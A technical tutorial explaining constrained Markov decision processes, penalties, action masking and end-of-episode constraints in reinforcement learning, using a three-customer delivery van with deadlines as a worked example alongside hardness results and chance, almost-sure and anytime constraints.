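# Constraints that can only be checked at the end: constrained Markov decision processes, penalties and action masking in reinforcement learning

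## What is a constraint in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for making decisions in sequence. A program acts, the situation changes, and a number called the reward scores the result. Over many attempts, training shifts the program towards choices that earn more reward. A constraint is a requirement that the outcome has to meet regardless of the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists constraints, along with uncertainty and delayed consequences, among the conditions under which such programs have to make decisions.

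Some constraints can be checked at every step, such as whether a warehouse robot has entered a forbidden zone. Others apply to the whole run and can only be confirmed at the end, such as whether a delivery van met all its deadlines. The timing matters for training because the later a constraint is checked, the harder it is to trace a failure to the choice that caused it.

### The Markov decision process

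The standard model of a task like this is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes in terms of states, actions, transitions and rewards. A state *s* describes the situation at one moment. An action *a* is something the program can do there. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and every step yields a reward *r*, which may be zero or negative. "Markov" means that the next state may depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. This is less restrictive than it may seem, because a designer can always put more of the past into the state. For example, the state for a delivery van needs to include the time and the customers still waiting, as well as the van's location.

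A policy, written π(*a*|*s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. An episode is one run of the task from the starting state to the end, and the trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode. Some tasks never end, so a requirement on the finished episode cannot apply to them.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, possibly with later rewards counting for less:

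R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which slightly favors policies that finish sooner. When the length of the episode is fixed and known in advance, γ can be 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards.

### The delivery example

A van leaves a depot at time 0, visits customers A, B and C once each, in any order, and drives back. The trip between the depot and A takes 1 unit of time, and every other trip takes 2. The van must reach A by time 4, B by 4 and C by 6, and it must be back at the depot by 7. Arriving exactly on a deadline counts as on time. Each trip burns 1 unit of fuel, except the hilly trip between A and B, which burns 4 in either direction. The reward for each trip is minus the fuel it burns, and γ is 1, so the return is minus the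 total fuel.

*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty of such tasks with a four-stop problem that has the same deadlines. It also has opening times (1 for A, 2 for B and C), but with the travel times given here the van could never arrive before them. The travel times and fuel charges are illustrative. Researchers call this kind of task the travelling salesman problem with time windows, and they train neural networks on versions with 50 or more stops. Problems of any size translate into a decision process in the same way. In *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (Bi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the state includes the partial route and the vehicle's load and time, the action selects the next stop, and the reward is minus the cost of the tour, given when the tour is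 complete.

With three customers there are only two real decisions, whom to visit first and whom to visit second. The rest of the round follows automatically, which leaves six possible episodes:

| Order | Arrival times | Lateness | Fuel | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | A 1, B 3, C 5, depot 7 | 0 | 7 | yes |
| A-C-B | A 1, C 3, B 5, depot 7 | 1 (at B) | 4 | no |
| B-A-C | B 2, A 4, C 6, depot 8 | 1 (at the depot) | 7 | no |
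| B-C-A | B 2, C 4, A 6, depot 7 | 2 (at A) | 4 | no |
| C-A-B | C 2, A 4, B 6, depot 8 | 3 (2 at B, 1 at the depot) | 7 | no |
| C-B-A | C 2, B 4, A 6, depot 7 | 2 (at A) | 7 | no |

Lateness here is the amount of time by which each arrival misses its deadline, added up over all four stops. In their 2024 paper, Bi and colleagues measure time-window violations the same way and also count the late stops.

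An episode is feasible if it meets every constraint. Only A-B-C is feasible, and it uses 7 units of fuel. The infeasible orders A-C-B and B-C-A use the least fuel, 4 units each, because visiting C between A and B keeps the van off the hill. The other three infeasible orders are late and use a lot of fuel, so there is no reason to choose them. One of them, B-A-C, reaches every customer on time and fails only on the way home. A policy that picks orders at random produces a feasible episode one time in six.

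### Learning from whole episodes

Policy gradient methods adjust θ directly, by running the policy and seeing how the episodes turn out. The simplest of them has the name REINFORCE, and after each episode it makes this change:

θ ← θ + η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(τ)

In this formula, τ is the trajectory, R is its return and η is a small step size. The baseline *b* is a reference value for the return of a typical episode. π(τ) is shorthand for the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to the actions in the episode, and ∇ log π(τ) is the direction to move θ to make those actions more likely. The update therefore raises the probability of the episode's actions if R is above *b* and lowers it if R is below *b*.

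The gradient has no term for the transition rule. The probability of a trajectory includes the transition probabilities, but the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms in that sum do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because the designer needs a way to run episodes and score them but doesn't need equations for how the world behaves.

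The delivery example shows what the baseline does. Every return there is either −4 or −7, so without a baseline, each update would make the sampled order less likely, even when its return was −4. The policy would improve only if the orders that return −7 lost more probability than those that return −4. Suppose the van has gone to A first and the policy now gives B and C a probability of one half each. The network has a score for how strongly the policy prefers C, and a softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities, makes the gradient of the log-probability with respect to this score +½ when the van goes to C and −½ when it goes to B. Without a baseline, going to C changes the score by ½ × (−4) = −2, and going to B changes it by −½ × (−7) = +3.5 (both in units of η), for an average of +0.75. If *b* is set to −6, the average return over all six orders, going to C changes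 the score by ½ × 2 = +1, and going to B changes it by −½ × (−1) = +0.5. The average is still +0.75, but both updates now raise the score.

According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the baseline can be any function of the state that does not depend on the action, and it affects only the variance of the gradient, not its expected value. This is because the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so any change in θ that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The changes sum to zero, so multiplying them all by the same constant adds nothing to the gradient on average.

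In routing work the baseline often comes from other attempts at the same problem. POMO, a widely used training method for routing networks, uses the average return of several sampled routes as the baseline, and its original form makes each route start at a different customer. This variety helps on ordinary routing problems, but when stops have deadlines, a bad first stop can make the whole route infeasible. In the delivery example only an order that begins with A can be feasible, so forced starts would make two routes out of three infeasible. Bi and colleagues saw the same effect in their 2024 experiments on easy problems with 50 stops, where about 50.70% of results were infeasible with forced starts and about 1.75% without them. They dropped the rule and sampled routes freely.

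If the designer trained the van's policy on fuel alone, each update after an A-B-C route would make that route less likely, because its return of −7 is below the average of −6. A-C-B and B-C-A return −4, so they would become more likely. The policy would start out producing a feasible route one time in six and end up never producing one. The learning would be working correctly, but the deadlines are not part of the quantity that training maximises.

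### Goals and requirements

If the reward was poorly designed, adding the deadlines to it is sometimes the right fix, depending on whether a deadline is a goal or a requirement. A goal is something to increase, and a good result on one goal can make up for a bad result on another. A requirement has a threshold. In *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) treat a solution that violates a requirement as inadmissible whatever its score on the objective. The task is then to find the best feasible solution. By that standard, A-B-C solves the delivery problem, even though no other order burns more fuel.

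A practical test for a constraint is whether a large enough gain elsewhere would excuse a violation. If customer B would accept a delay of one time unit in return for a lower price, punctuality is a preference that the designer should trade off against fuel, but if B is a hospital waiting for blood, it is a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues treat this as a question about the problem that should be settled before anyone picks an algorithm. They concede that a hard limit can separate acceptable from unacceptable results more sharply than the problem warrants. As an example of a justified hard limit, they give a model meant to run on a particular device, which does not ship if it exceeds the memory budget, however accurate it is.

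They also make a point about accountability that I find persuasive in the van's case, where the numbers are small enough to follow.

Anyone can check a stated threshold. Moving B's deadline from 4 to 5 would make A-C-B feasible and cut the fuel bill from 7 to 4, and everyone concerned could see that the rule had changed. If lateness were just another term in the reward, a designer could get the same result by giving that term less weight, and the change would look like routine tuning.

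A more basic objection to keeping requirements separate comes from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify exactly what goals must be like for this to hold. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Many problems are easiest to state with several objectives, such as a self-driving car's safety, efficiency and comfort. Merging the objectives into one reward can also fail even with ideal weights, because the best policy under a constraint sometimes has to choose at random, while a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not. This difficulty doesn't arise in the van example, which has one feasible order and no tolerance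 for lateness. A single reward that scored every late order far below −7 would pick out A-B-C, though someone would still have to decide how far below.

Penalising failure in this way is one of the two main ways to handle a requirement. The van may drive any order, but a late round loses some of its reward. The other way is masking, which sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the policy chooses. *Guardian* (2025) expresses the permitted actions as a function g(*s*, *a*) that equals 1 for an allowed action and 0 for any other, and so treats safety as a fixed limit on the policy instead of a cost. Most neural routing solvers use masks, according to Bi and colleagues (2026), while penalties belong to more recent work on harder constraints. Either method can be used with a constrained Markov decision process, the version of the model that keeps costs separate from the reward.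 In the delivery example, a penalty leaves all six orders available but changes how they rank, while a perfect mask leaves only A-B-C, so the policy has nothing left to learn.

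## Why can some constraints be checked only at the end of an episode?

A perfect mask for the delivery van requires knowing, before every trip, whether the round can still succeed. In many tasks nobody knows this until the episode is over, for four common reasons. The constraint may apply to a total or a final value. The steps may interact, so that a sequence of individually legal steps can still break the constraint. The test may need a finished object and a slow simulation. Or the test may be a person's judgement of the whole run.

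### Totals and final values

A hybrid car has an engine and a battery, and a controller decides from moment to moment how much power comes from each. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, train such a controller on a drive of 3,605 steps. The battery may drain and recharge along the way, but the drive has to end with the charge between 0.548 and 0.552 of capacity. Their measure of violation is

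max(|x − 0.55| − 0.002, 0)

where x is the charge at the last step. A drive that ends at 0.56 has a violation of 0.008, and a drive is feasible if the violation is zero.

The controller can read the charge at every step, but the constraint applies only to the charge at the end of the episode. A charge of 0.40 halfway through is therefore not a violation, and 0.55 at that point doesn't guarantee that the final charge will meet the constraint. Rownak and colleagues mention two requirements of the same form, putting a spacecraft into orbit and reaching a required purity at the end of a production run.

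A limit on a total is slightly different because a violation can be detected early. If the van had to finish its round on 7 units of fuel, the designer would know about a violation as soon as the van burned more than that, but could confirm success only at the end. Rules about stretches of behaviour can work the same way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024), a trajectory is safe only if every segment of it is safe, so one unsafe segment is enough to make it unsafe, but it can't be confirmed safe until the final step. A low charge partway through the drive doesn't mean the van has missed its battery target, because the charge can rise again as long as enough of the drive remains.

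### Legal steps that add up to an impossible round

Suppose the van has served A at time 1. It can reach B at time 3, one unit before B's deadline, or C at time 3, three units before C's deadline. If it goes to C, that trip breaks no rule, but the van can then reach B no earlier than time 5, one unit after B's deadline.

Bi and colleagues (2024) use the same fork to distinguish local from global feasibility. An action is locally feasible if it breaks no constraint immediately, and globally feasible if the episode can still meet every constraint afterwards.

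A local mask, which removes only the actions that break a constraint immediately, does not help this van. The van can reach any of the three customers in time from the depot, so the mask allows all of them. At the second decision it allows both remaining customers, whichever customer the van visited first. It forbids a trip only when no other trip is left. A policy that picks at random among the allowed trips therefore completes a feasible round one time in six, the same as with no mask.

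In some problems a local mask is enough. If a van's only limit is how much it can carry, and it may return to the depot to reload, it can always finish the job from wherever it is. In their 2026 paper, Bi and colleagues classify such problems as simple and the single van with time windows as complex. A second van would also make the time windows easier to meet. If one van goes to A and C, another can leave the depot at time 0 and reach B at time 2. The 2024 paper gives this as the reason why time windows cause less trouble for fleets. The difficulty can also arise without deadlines. The 2024 paper studies a freighter that takes on load as it visits ports of limited depth, so it may be unable to enter a shallow port later in the voyage that it could have entered earlier.

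### The exact set of safe actions

The designer would like to know which next actions leave at least one feasible ending. Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *LMask*, define this set for routes. If *h* is the route so far, the set is

S(h) = {a : at least one completion of the route after h and then a is feasible}

An exact mask allows the actions in S(h) and forbids all others. For the van, S contains only A when the van is at the depot, only B after A, and only C after A and B. If the route begins any other way, S is empty.

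Li and colleagues point out that the usual way of building a route one stop at a time assumes that the rest of the problem always has a solution. Without deadlines this is true, because the van can visit the remaining customers in any order. With deadlines, including B in the set means finding an order for the remaining stops that meets every deadline, and excluding C means showing that no such order exists. Both are smaller versions of the original problem, with the van starting from a different place at a later time. At the depot, checking whether the set is empty is the same as checking whether the problem has any feasible route. The exact mask therefore requires a complete answer about feasibility, though not the best route.

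With three customers, there are only six possible orders to check. Fifty customers have about 3 × 10⁶⁴, which is far too many to check one by one, so the designer needs a faster method.

### Why deciding feasibility is NP-hard

In the theory of computation, a method counts as fast if its running time on a problem of size *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can verify a proposed solution. "Is there a route that meets every deadline?" belongs to NP, because anyone given a route can add up the travel times and compare them with the deadlines. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

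*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that the standard way to prove a problem hard is to take a problem already known to be NP-complete and show how to rewrite it quickly as the new problem. Rewriting the new problem as the old one would show only that the old one is at least as hard as the new one.

*Local search in routing problems with time windows* (Savelsbergh, 1984) gives such a proof for the travelling salesman problem with time windows. The proof starts from 3-PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether 3*m* whole numbers that add up to *m* × *B*, each between *B*/4 and *B*/2, can be split into *m* groups that each add up to *B*. Because of the size limits, every group must have exactly three numbers.

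Savelsbergh turns each number into a customer whose window is open for the whole tour, and makes the trip away from that customer take as long as the number. There are also *m* − 1 extra stops, the first open only at time *B*, the second only at 2*B* and so on. Trips away from these stops take no time. The tour must end by time *mB*.

For example, suppose the numbers are 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, with *m* = 2 and *B* = 20. The salesman has to be at the one extra stop at exactly time 20 and finish by time 40. Serving 6, 6 and 8 first takes exactly 20 units, and the remaining 6, 7 and 7 take another 20. If the salesman serves 6, 6 and 7 first, he reaches the extra stop one unit early and has to wait. The remaining 6, 7 and 8 then take 21 units, so the tour ends at 41. The mistake happens in the first half, but the salesman is not late until the end of the tour. An on-time tour exists only if the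 numbers split evenly, so a fast test for on-time tours would also solve 3-PARTITION.

The theorem covers only feasibility, not cost. It holds "in the strong sense", meaning the problem stays hard even when its numbers are small. An exact mask shows at the first step whether a feasible solution exists, so computing the mask is at least as hard as deciding feasibility.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many actual problems are much easier. According to *Beware of the Classical Benchmark Instances for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025), a simple exact algorithm solves each of the classical time-window benchmarks with 50 or more customers in less than ten seconds, though wider windows can produce harder problems. Finding a single route may therefore be easy, but training with an exact mask requires far more computation. A straightforward mask would test every remaining customer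 at every step, or 1,275 tests for one route with 50 customers. At one second per test, that is about 21 minutes per route, and training uses a very large number of routes.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state in which no rule has been broken yet but every continuation will break one. The van reaches a dead end when it drives to B first. In the order B-A-C, it isn't late until it reaches the depot, three trips after the mistake.

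Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not a violation itself but every sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer avoid doing so, even if it brakes at once. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. With hard braking of 8 m/s², the car would need about 31 metres to stop, so it would hit the curb at about 79 km/h.

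*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "unviable" for states where failure can no longer be avoided, including those where it has already happened. Its example is a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back up. By the usual engineering definition, the car is safe until it crashes, which is one reason to be careful with the word "safe" in this literature.

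A check that covers only the next step misses these states. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car that follows another under a rule that the gap must still be positive at the next step. A car going much too fast passes this check because it will not collide at the next step. They call a state initially feasible if some policy can pass the check from there, and endlessly feasible if every policy that passes the check now can keep passing it forever.

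The delivery example shows how strict endless feasibility is. The depot is not a dead end, because the van can still take the route A-B-C. But the depot is not endlessly feasible under a local check, because the check also allows the van to drive to B first. A designer can rely on a one-step check only if every state that passes it is endlessly feasible.

The natural response is to look further ahead, and how well this works depends on how long a mistake can take to show. For a car, the limit is the time it takes to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume that such a limit exists, and in their experiments with simulated robots they predict 10 steps ahead. This seems reasonable for a robot about to fall over. It is much less helpful in routing, where a bad first stop may not show until the van returns to the depot, so looking far enough ahead amounts to solving the rest of the problem.

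### Finished objects and slow simulations

Rochefort-Beaudoin, Vadean and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Design Through Reinforcement Learning*, train a program to design a flat structure by placing eight bars, one at a time. The structure must carry a load to a support on the opposite side without using more than a set volume of material. The program gets a score only after the last bar, and the score is zero if the structure is too large or leaves the load and the support unconnected. Checking the connection after the first bar would make no sense, because later bars can close the gap. The designer could check the volume after every bar, though, and stop as soon as the structure is too large, because adding bars never reduces the volume.

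Some checks could be made earlier but are left to the end to save computing time. Scoring the structure's stiffness takes a finite element analysis, a simulation that divides the structure into small pieces and computes how they deform under the load. Two versions of the task run this analysis once per episode. A third runs it after every bar, so that the program has data on where the strain is. The third version gave the best results, but the extra analyses slowed training.

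*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) considers civil engineering tasks in which each action refines a design, and checking whether a refinement is allowed may take extensive simulation. Nobody can simulate every possible building in advance to prepare a mask. In the paper's setting, however, the result of a check isn't random, so the program never has to try the same forbidden action twice.

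End-of-episode checks also vary in how much information they give. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, call a constraint quantifiable if the check shows how far a solution is from the limit. The van's lateness is quantifiable, since A-C-B is late by 1 and C-A-B by 3. Other checks return only yes or no. One of their examples is a simulator that raises a flag if toxicity reached a certain level, with no record of when this happened or how high the level was. In the worst case, the simulation crashes, and the designer learns that some constraint failed but not which one. They also separate constraints that need a simulation from those that can be checked without one. It makes sense to check those that don't need a simulation first if failing them would make the simulation's output meaningless.

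### Judgements on a whole run

Dangerous driving is hard to define with a formula. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes as examples. A formula would have to account for all the nearby cars and pedestrians, and people disagree about what is risky. The paper's method instead has an evaluator, either a person or a program, label recorded drives as safe or unsafe. The evaluator works between rounds of training because a car in traffic may have to act before the evaluator could judge the situation.

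The evaluator can label a whole drive or cut it into segments. A segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment, so the label on a long segment doesn't show which moment was unsafe. Shorter segments narrow this down but take more of the evaluator's time. In *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025), the program receives only an approval or a rejection of each complete trajectory, and has to estimate from these which steps caused the violations. It is not given a formula for the cost or told how much violation the evaluator will tolerate. Some of the tests use noisy or inconsistent labels, which is realistic if two people can disagree about the same overtake.

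### Missing time, missing computation and unreliable answers

A designer's options for handling a late check depend on why the constraint can't be checked earlier. Halfway through a drive, the battery's final charge still depends on the road ahead and on decisions the controller has not made yet, so even a faster computer could not determine it. The designer can wait for the result and train on it, or forecast the final charge and leave some margin.

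Nobody can know yet whether the van's round will be on time, because that depends on the policy's later choices, but whether it can still be on time is already settled. Once the van has gone from A to C, it can no longer finish on time, and anyone with enough computing time could work that out before it leaves C. Better algorithms and faster approximations therefore help, including masks that look a few steps ahead and methods that backtrack from dead ends. For the building, a faster simulation would likewise allow earlier and more frequent checks. If traffic made the van's travel times random, the answer would depend partly on future events, and the most anyone could compute would be the probability that the round can still succeed.

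The evaluator may mislabel a drive even after seeing all of it, and neither waiting nor more computing power will correct the label. Clearer instructions or a second opinion can reduce these errors, but longer training on the same labels may teach the policy the evaluator's mistakes along with the rule.

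## How does a constrained Markov decision process express such a constraint?

However late a check comes, it eventually gives a result, and a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) treats that result as a cost. A CMDP has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus one or more costs that the designer keeps apart from the reward. Each cost has a budget. The task is to find the policy that solves

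maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the return of an episode, C is its total cost, d is the budget, and E is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. If there are several requirements, each has its own cost and its own budget.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and one of the book's examples is a queue. A limit on an average suits a queue, where one long wait does little harm, but it suits a van carrying blood less well, because the limit applies to the policy as a whole and single episodes may exceed it. Researchers often call a policy feasible if it meets the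 budget on average, even when some of its episodes are infeasible.

### A verdict as a cost

Suppose the check gives only a yes or a no. The designer can set the cost of every step to 0, except that the last step costs 1 if the episode turned out infeasible. This is a terminal cost. Its average is

E[C] = 1 × P(infeasible) + 0 × P(feasible) = P(infeasible)

so the budget d is an allowed failure rate, and d = 0.1 permits one infeasible episode in ten. Kushwaha and colleagues give spacecraft landing as a typical use, with a cost of 1 for a crash and a small accepted risk as the budget.

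Setting d = 0 forbids failure altogether, provided the cost is never negative, because a non-negative quantity can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. If the designer defined the cost as the sum of each arrival time minus its deadline, early arrivals would count as negative costs and cancel late ones. The order A-C-B reaches A three units early, C three units early, B one unit late and the depot exactly on time. Its total would be −5, which is within a budget of 0 even though B's delivery was late.

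The cost can also measure how badly an episode failed. If the cost is the van's total lateness and the budget is 0.1, the van may drive A-C-B, which is late by 1, in up to 10% of its rounds, or B-C-A, which is late by 2, in up to 5%. Which kind of cost to use depends on whether the customers mind the number of late rounds or the length of the delays.

### The van with a failure budget of 0.1

Suppose the dispatcher accepts one late round in ten, and let q be the share of rounds that are late. The on-time order A-B-C burns 7 units of fuel and no late order burns less than 4, so the mean fuel is at least

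7(1 − q) + 4q = 7 − 3q

With q at most 0.1, the lowest possible mean is 6.7. The van reaches it by always going to A first, then to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1.

This policy meets its budget, but about 100 of every 1,000 rounds will be late, and nobody can promise a customer that a particular round will be on time. The policy deliberately chooses a late route in those rounds because it saves fuel, and customer B bears every delay. If the late rounds used B-C-A instead, customer A would bear every delay, with the same fuel use and failure rate. A designer who objects to one customer bearing every delay can give A and B separate costs with a budget of 0.05 each. The best policy then uses A-B-C in 90% of rounds, A-C-B in 5% and B-C-A in 5%.

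The average also covers different starting situations. Suppose that on half of all days a tunnel lets the van avoid the hill, so that A-B-C burns only 4 units. Being late has no benefit on those days, so the van can use the whole budget on the hilly days and be late on 20% of them. If only one day in ten were hilly, it could be late on every hilly day. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best whatever the mix of starting states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which, under a constraint, the best probability for an action depends on how often episodes start in each state.

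The best policy for the van also has to randomise. Otherwise the van would drive the same order every time, and its failure rate would be either 0 or 1. Only A-B-C would meet the budget, at 7 units of fuel. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if some policy meets all the budgets, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a non-random one. With a single failure budget, the van's extra action is going to C after A. With separate budgets for A and B, it needs a second extra action, going to B first, which it must take in 5% of rounds.

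Choosing at random may be hard to defend to the customer who loses. According to the blog post, it raises problems of accountability and explanation, and *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. If the designer rules out randomness, the van uses 0.3 more units of fuel per round. In general, the loss can be much larger, and the best non-random policy is also harder to compute.

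### Occupancy measures and the linear program

A designer who knows the transition rule of a small CMDP can solve it exactly using the occupancy measure. For a task with episodes, this is the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*. The discounted version gives later steps less weight. The expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the occupancy measure times the reward, and the expected cost is the same sum with the cost in place of the reward. Both are linear in the occupancy measure, although they depend on the policy's probabilities in a complicated way.

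An occupancy measure has to be consistent: a policy leaves a state as often as it enters it. This condition is linear too, so the whole task becomes a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. For the van, let x(AB) be the share of rounds that visit A and then B, and so on for the other orders. The program is to minimise

7x(AB) + 4x(AC) + 7x(BA) + 4x(BC) + 7x(CA) + 7x(CB)

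where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1, and all of them except x(AB) add up to at most 0.1. One solution is x(AB) = 0.9 and x(AC) = 0.1. The policy follows by division. After A, the probability of going to C is 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1.

Linear programs can be solved quickly relative to the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of customers, so this is consistent with the result that deciding whether an on-time route exists is NP-hard. The van's state includes the set of customers still waiting, and fifty customers have 2⁵⁰ such sets, about 10¹⁵, before counting the van's location and the time. For a problem of that size, the designer has to train a policy on sampled episodes.

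### Why one reward cannot replace the budget

If the budget is replaced by a penalty, where the cost is multiplied by a weight λ and subtracted from the reward, no value of λ singles out the policy that the dispatcher wants. With a failure cost of 1, A-B-C scores −7 and A-C-B scores −4 − λ. If λ is below 3, the best policy is always late, and if λ is above 3, the best policy is never late. At exactly 3, every mixture of the two orders scores −7, so the policy that is late in 10% of rounds ties with the one that is late every time.

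The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option equally often, every strategy breaks even, so a player who only maximises winnings against that opponent has no reason to play evenly. Playing evenly is still right, because an opponent who adjusts could exploit any other strategy. A method that keeps adjusting λ during training can use the same idea.

A robot in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) faces the same difficulty as the vans. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability at each step, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place.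 Suppose that time at the base earns 1 and time in either region earns *w*. If *w* is below 1, the robot earns the most by returning to the base at every opportunity, which leaves only half its time for the two regions together. If *w* is above 1, it earns the most by entering one region and never leaving. If *w* is exactly 1, all behaviour earns the same.

### Averages, probabilities and certainties

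The most common kind of constraint in this literature is a budget on the average cost, partly because it leads to a linear program. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) shows that a policy can meet such a budget and still far exceed it in some episodes. In the paper, simulated robots incur a cost of 1 for every step on which they move too fast, with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten averages 10, which is well within the budget, although one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

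A designer who wants to prevent this can constrain the distribution of the cost instead of its average. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds the budget. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to be within the budget with probability 1. An anytime constraint requires the running total to be within the budget after every step, also with probability 1. The table applies each constraint to the van, with total lateness as the cost and a budget of 0.5.

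| Constraint | Condition | Best policy | Mean fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | E[C] ≤ 0.5 | A-B-C and A-C-B, half the time each | 5.5 |
| Chance, 10% | P(C > 0.5) ≤ 0.1 | A-B-C 90%, a 4-fuel order 10% | 6.7 |
| Almost sure | P(C ≤ 0.5) = 1 | A-B-C always | 7 |
| Anytime | P(running total ≤ 0.5 at every step) = 1 | A-B-C always | 7 |

The last two rows agree because lateness can only accumulate. They can differ when a cost can be negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) uses negative costs for refuelling stops. Suppose the van has a tank of 5 units and can take on 3 more at C. The order A-B-C burns 7, so its net consumption at the end is 4, which satisfies an almost-sure constraint. Only the anytime constraint rules this order out, because the van has burned all 5 units by the time it reaches B and can't drive on to C.

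With a terminal cost of 0 or 1, an expectation constraint and a chance constraint are equivalent, since the average cost is the probability of failure. The choice between them matters when costs vary in size. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues) also considers a limit on the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget. This limit counts a large violation more heavily than a small one and does not let episodes far below the budget offset those above it. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews the mathematical relations among the common formulations.

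Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, raise a different objection to averages taken from the start of an episode. A robot may have a low collision risk when it sets out but a high one once it enters a crowded, narrow passage. Their constraint limits the expected future cost after every history the policy can reach, and the limit may depend on the current state. The 90/10 policy would fail with a limit of 0.1 in every state, because the van's risk of being late is 10% at the depot but 100% after it has gone from A to C. The only policy that passes is to take A-B-C every time.

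### How hard each kind is to solve

The constraints also differ in how much computation they require. If the policy may randomise, an expectation constraint is easy to handle with the linear program. McMahan and Zhu prove that an anytime constraint makes the problem NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness in the environment. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step the agent either takes the next item or leaves it. The reward is the item's value, the cost is its weight and the budget is the weight limit. Randomising does not help, because for every random policy that always respects the limit, some non-random policy does at least as well.

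The knapsack problem also shows why constraints on averages are easier to handle. Under an expectation constraint, a program with a weight limit of 5 can take an item of weight 10 half the time. This amounts to packing half the item, and the knapsack problem is easy when items can be divided.

If the policy may not randomise, expectation constraints become hard too. The blog post gives Eugene Feinberg's proof, which uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem of deciding whether a network of N points contains a loop that visits every point exactly once. Suppose a program moves around the network and earns 1 each time it leaves a chosen starting point, with discount factor γ. If it always makes the same move from a given point and returns to the start every *m* steps, its total reward is 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints can force this total to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ), so the program has to return after exactly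 N steps. It can't visit any other point twice before returning, because it would then repeat the same moves and never reach the start, so it must visit every point once. Deciding whether a non-random policy can meet the two constraints therefore solves the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

Much of what these results rule out can still be done approximately. For a single expectation, almost-sure or anytime constraint, McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds, in polynomial time, a non-random policy that respects the budget and comes as close to the best return as the designer likes. It does not cover chance constraints, for which even finding a non-random policy that meets the constraint is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers them by relaxing the budget. The resulting policy earns at least the optimal return, but its cost may exceed the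 budget by a small ε. For a chance constraint, this means that the cost exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ + ε, where B is the budget and δ the permitted probability. The method works only when costs are of moderate size and the number of constraints is fixed.

How much an excess of ε matters depends on the cost. A van that is late by a few seconds is probably acceptable. But if each episode either passes or fails, exceeding a chance constraint by ε means a slightly higher failure rate. The running time of these algorithms also depends on the number of states, like that of the linear program, so they don't make a route with 50 customers any easier to solve.

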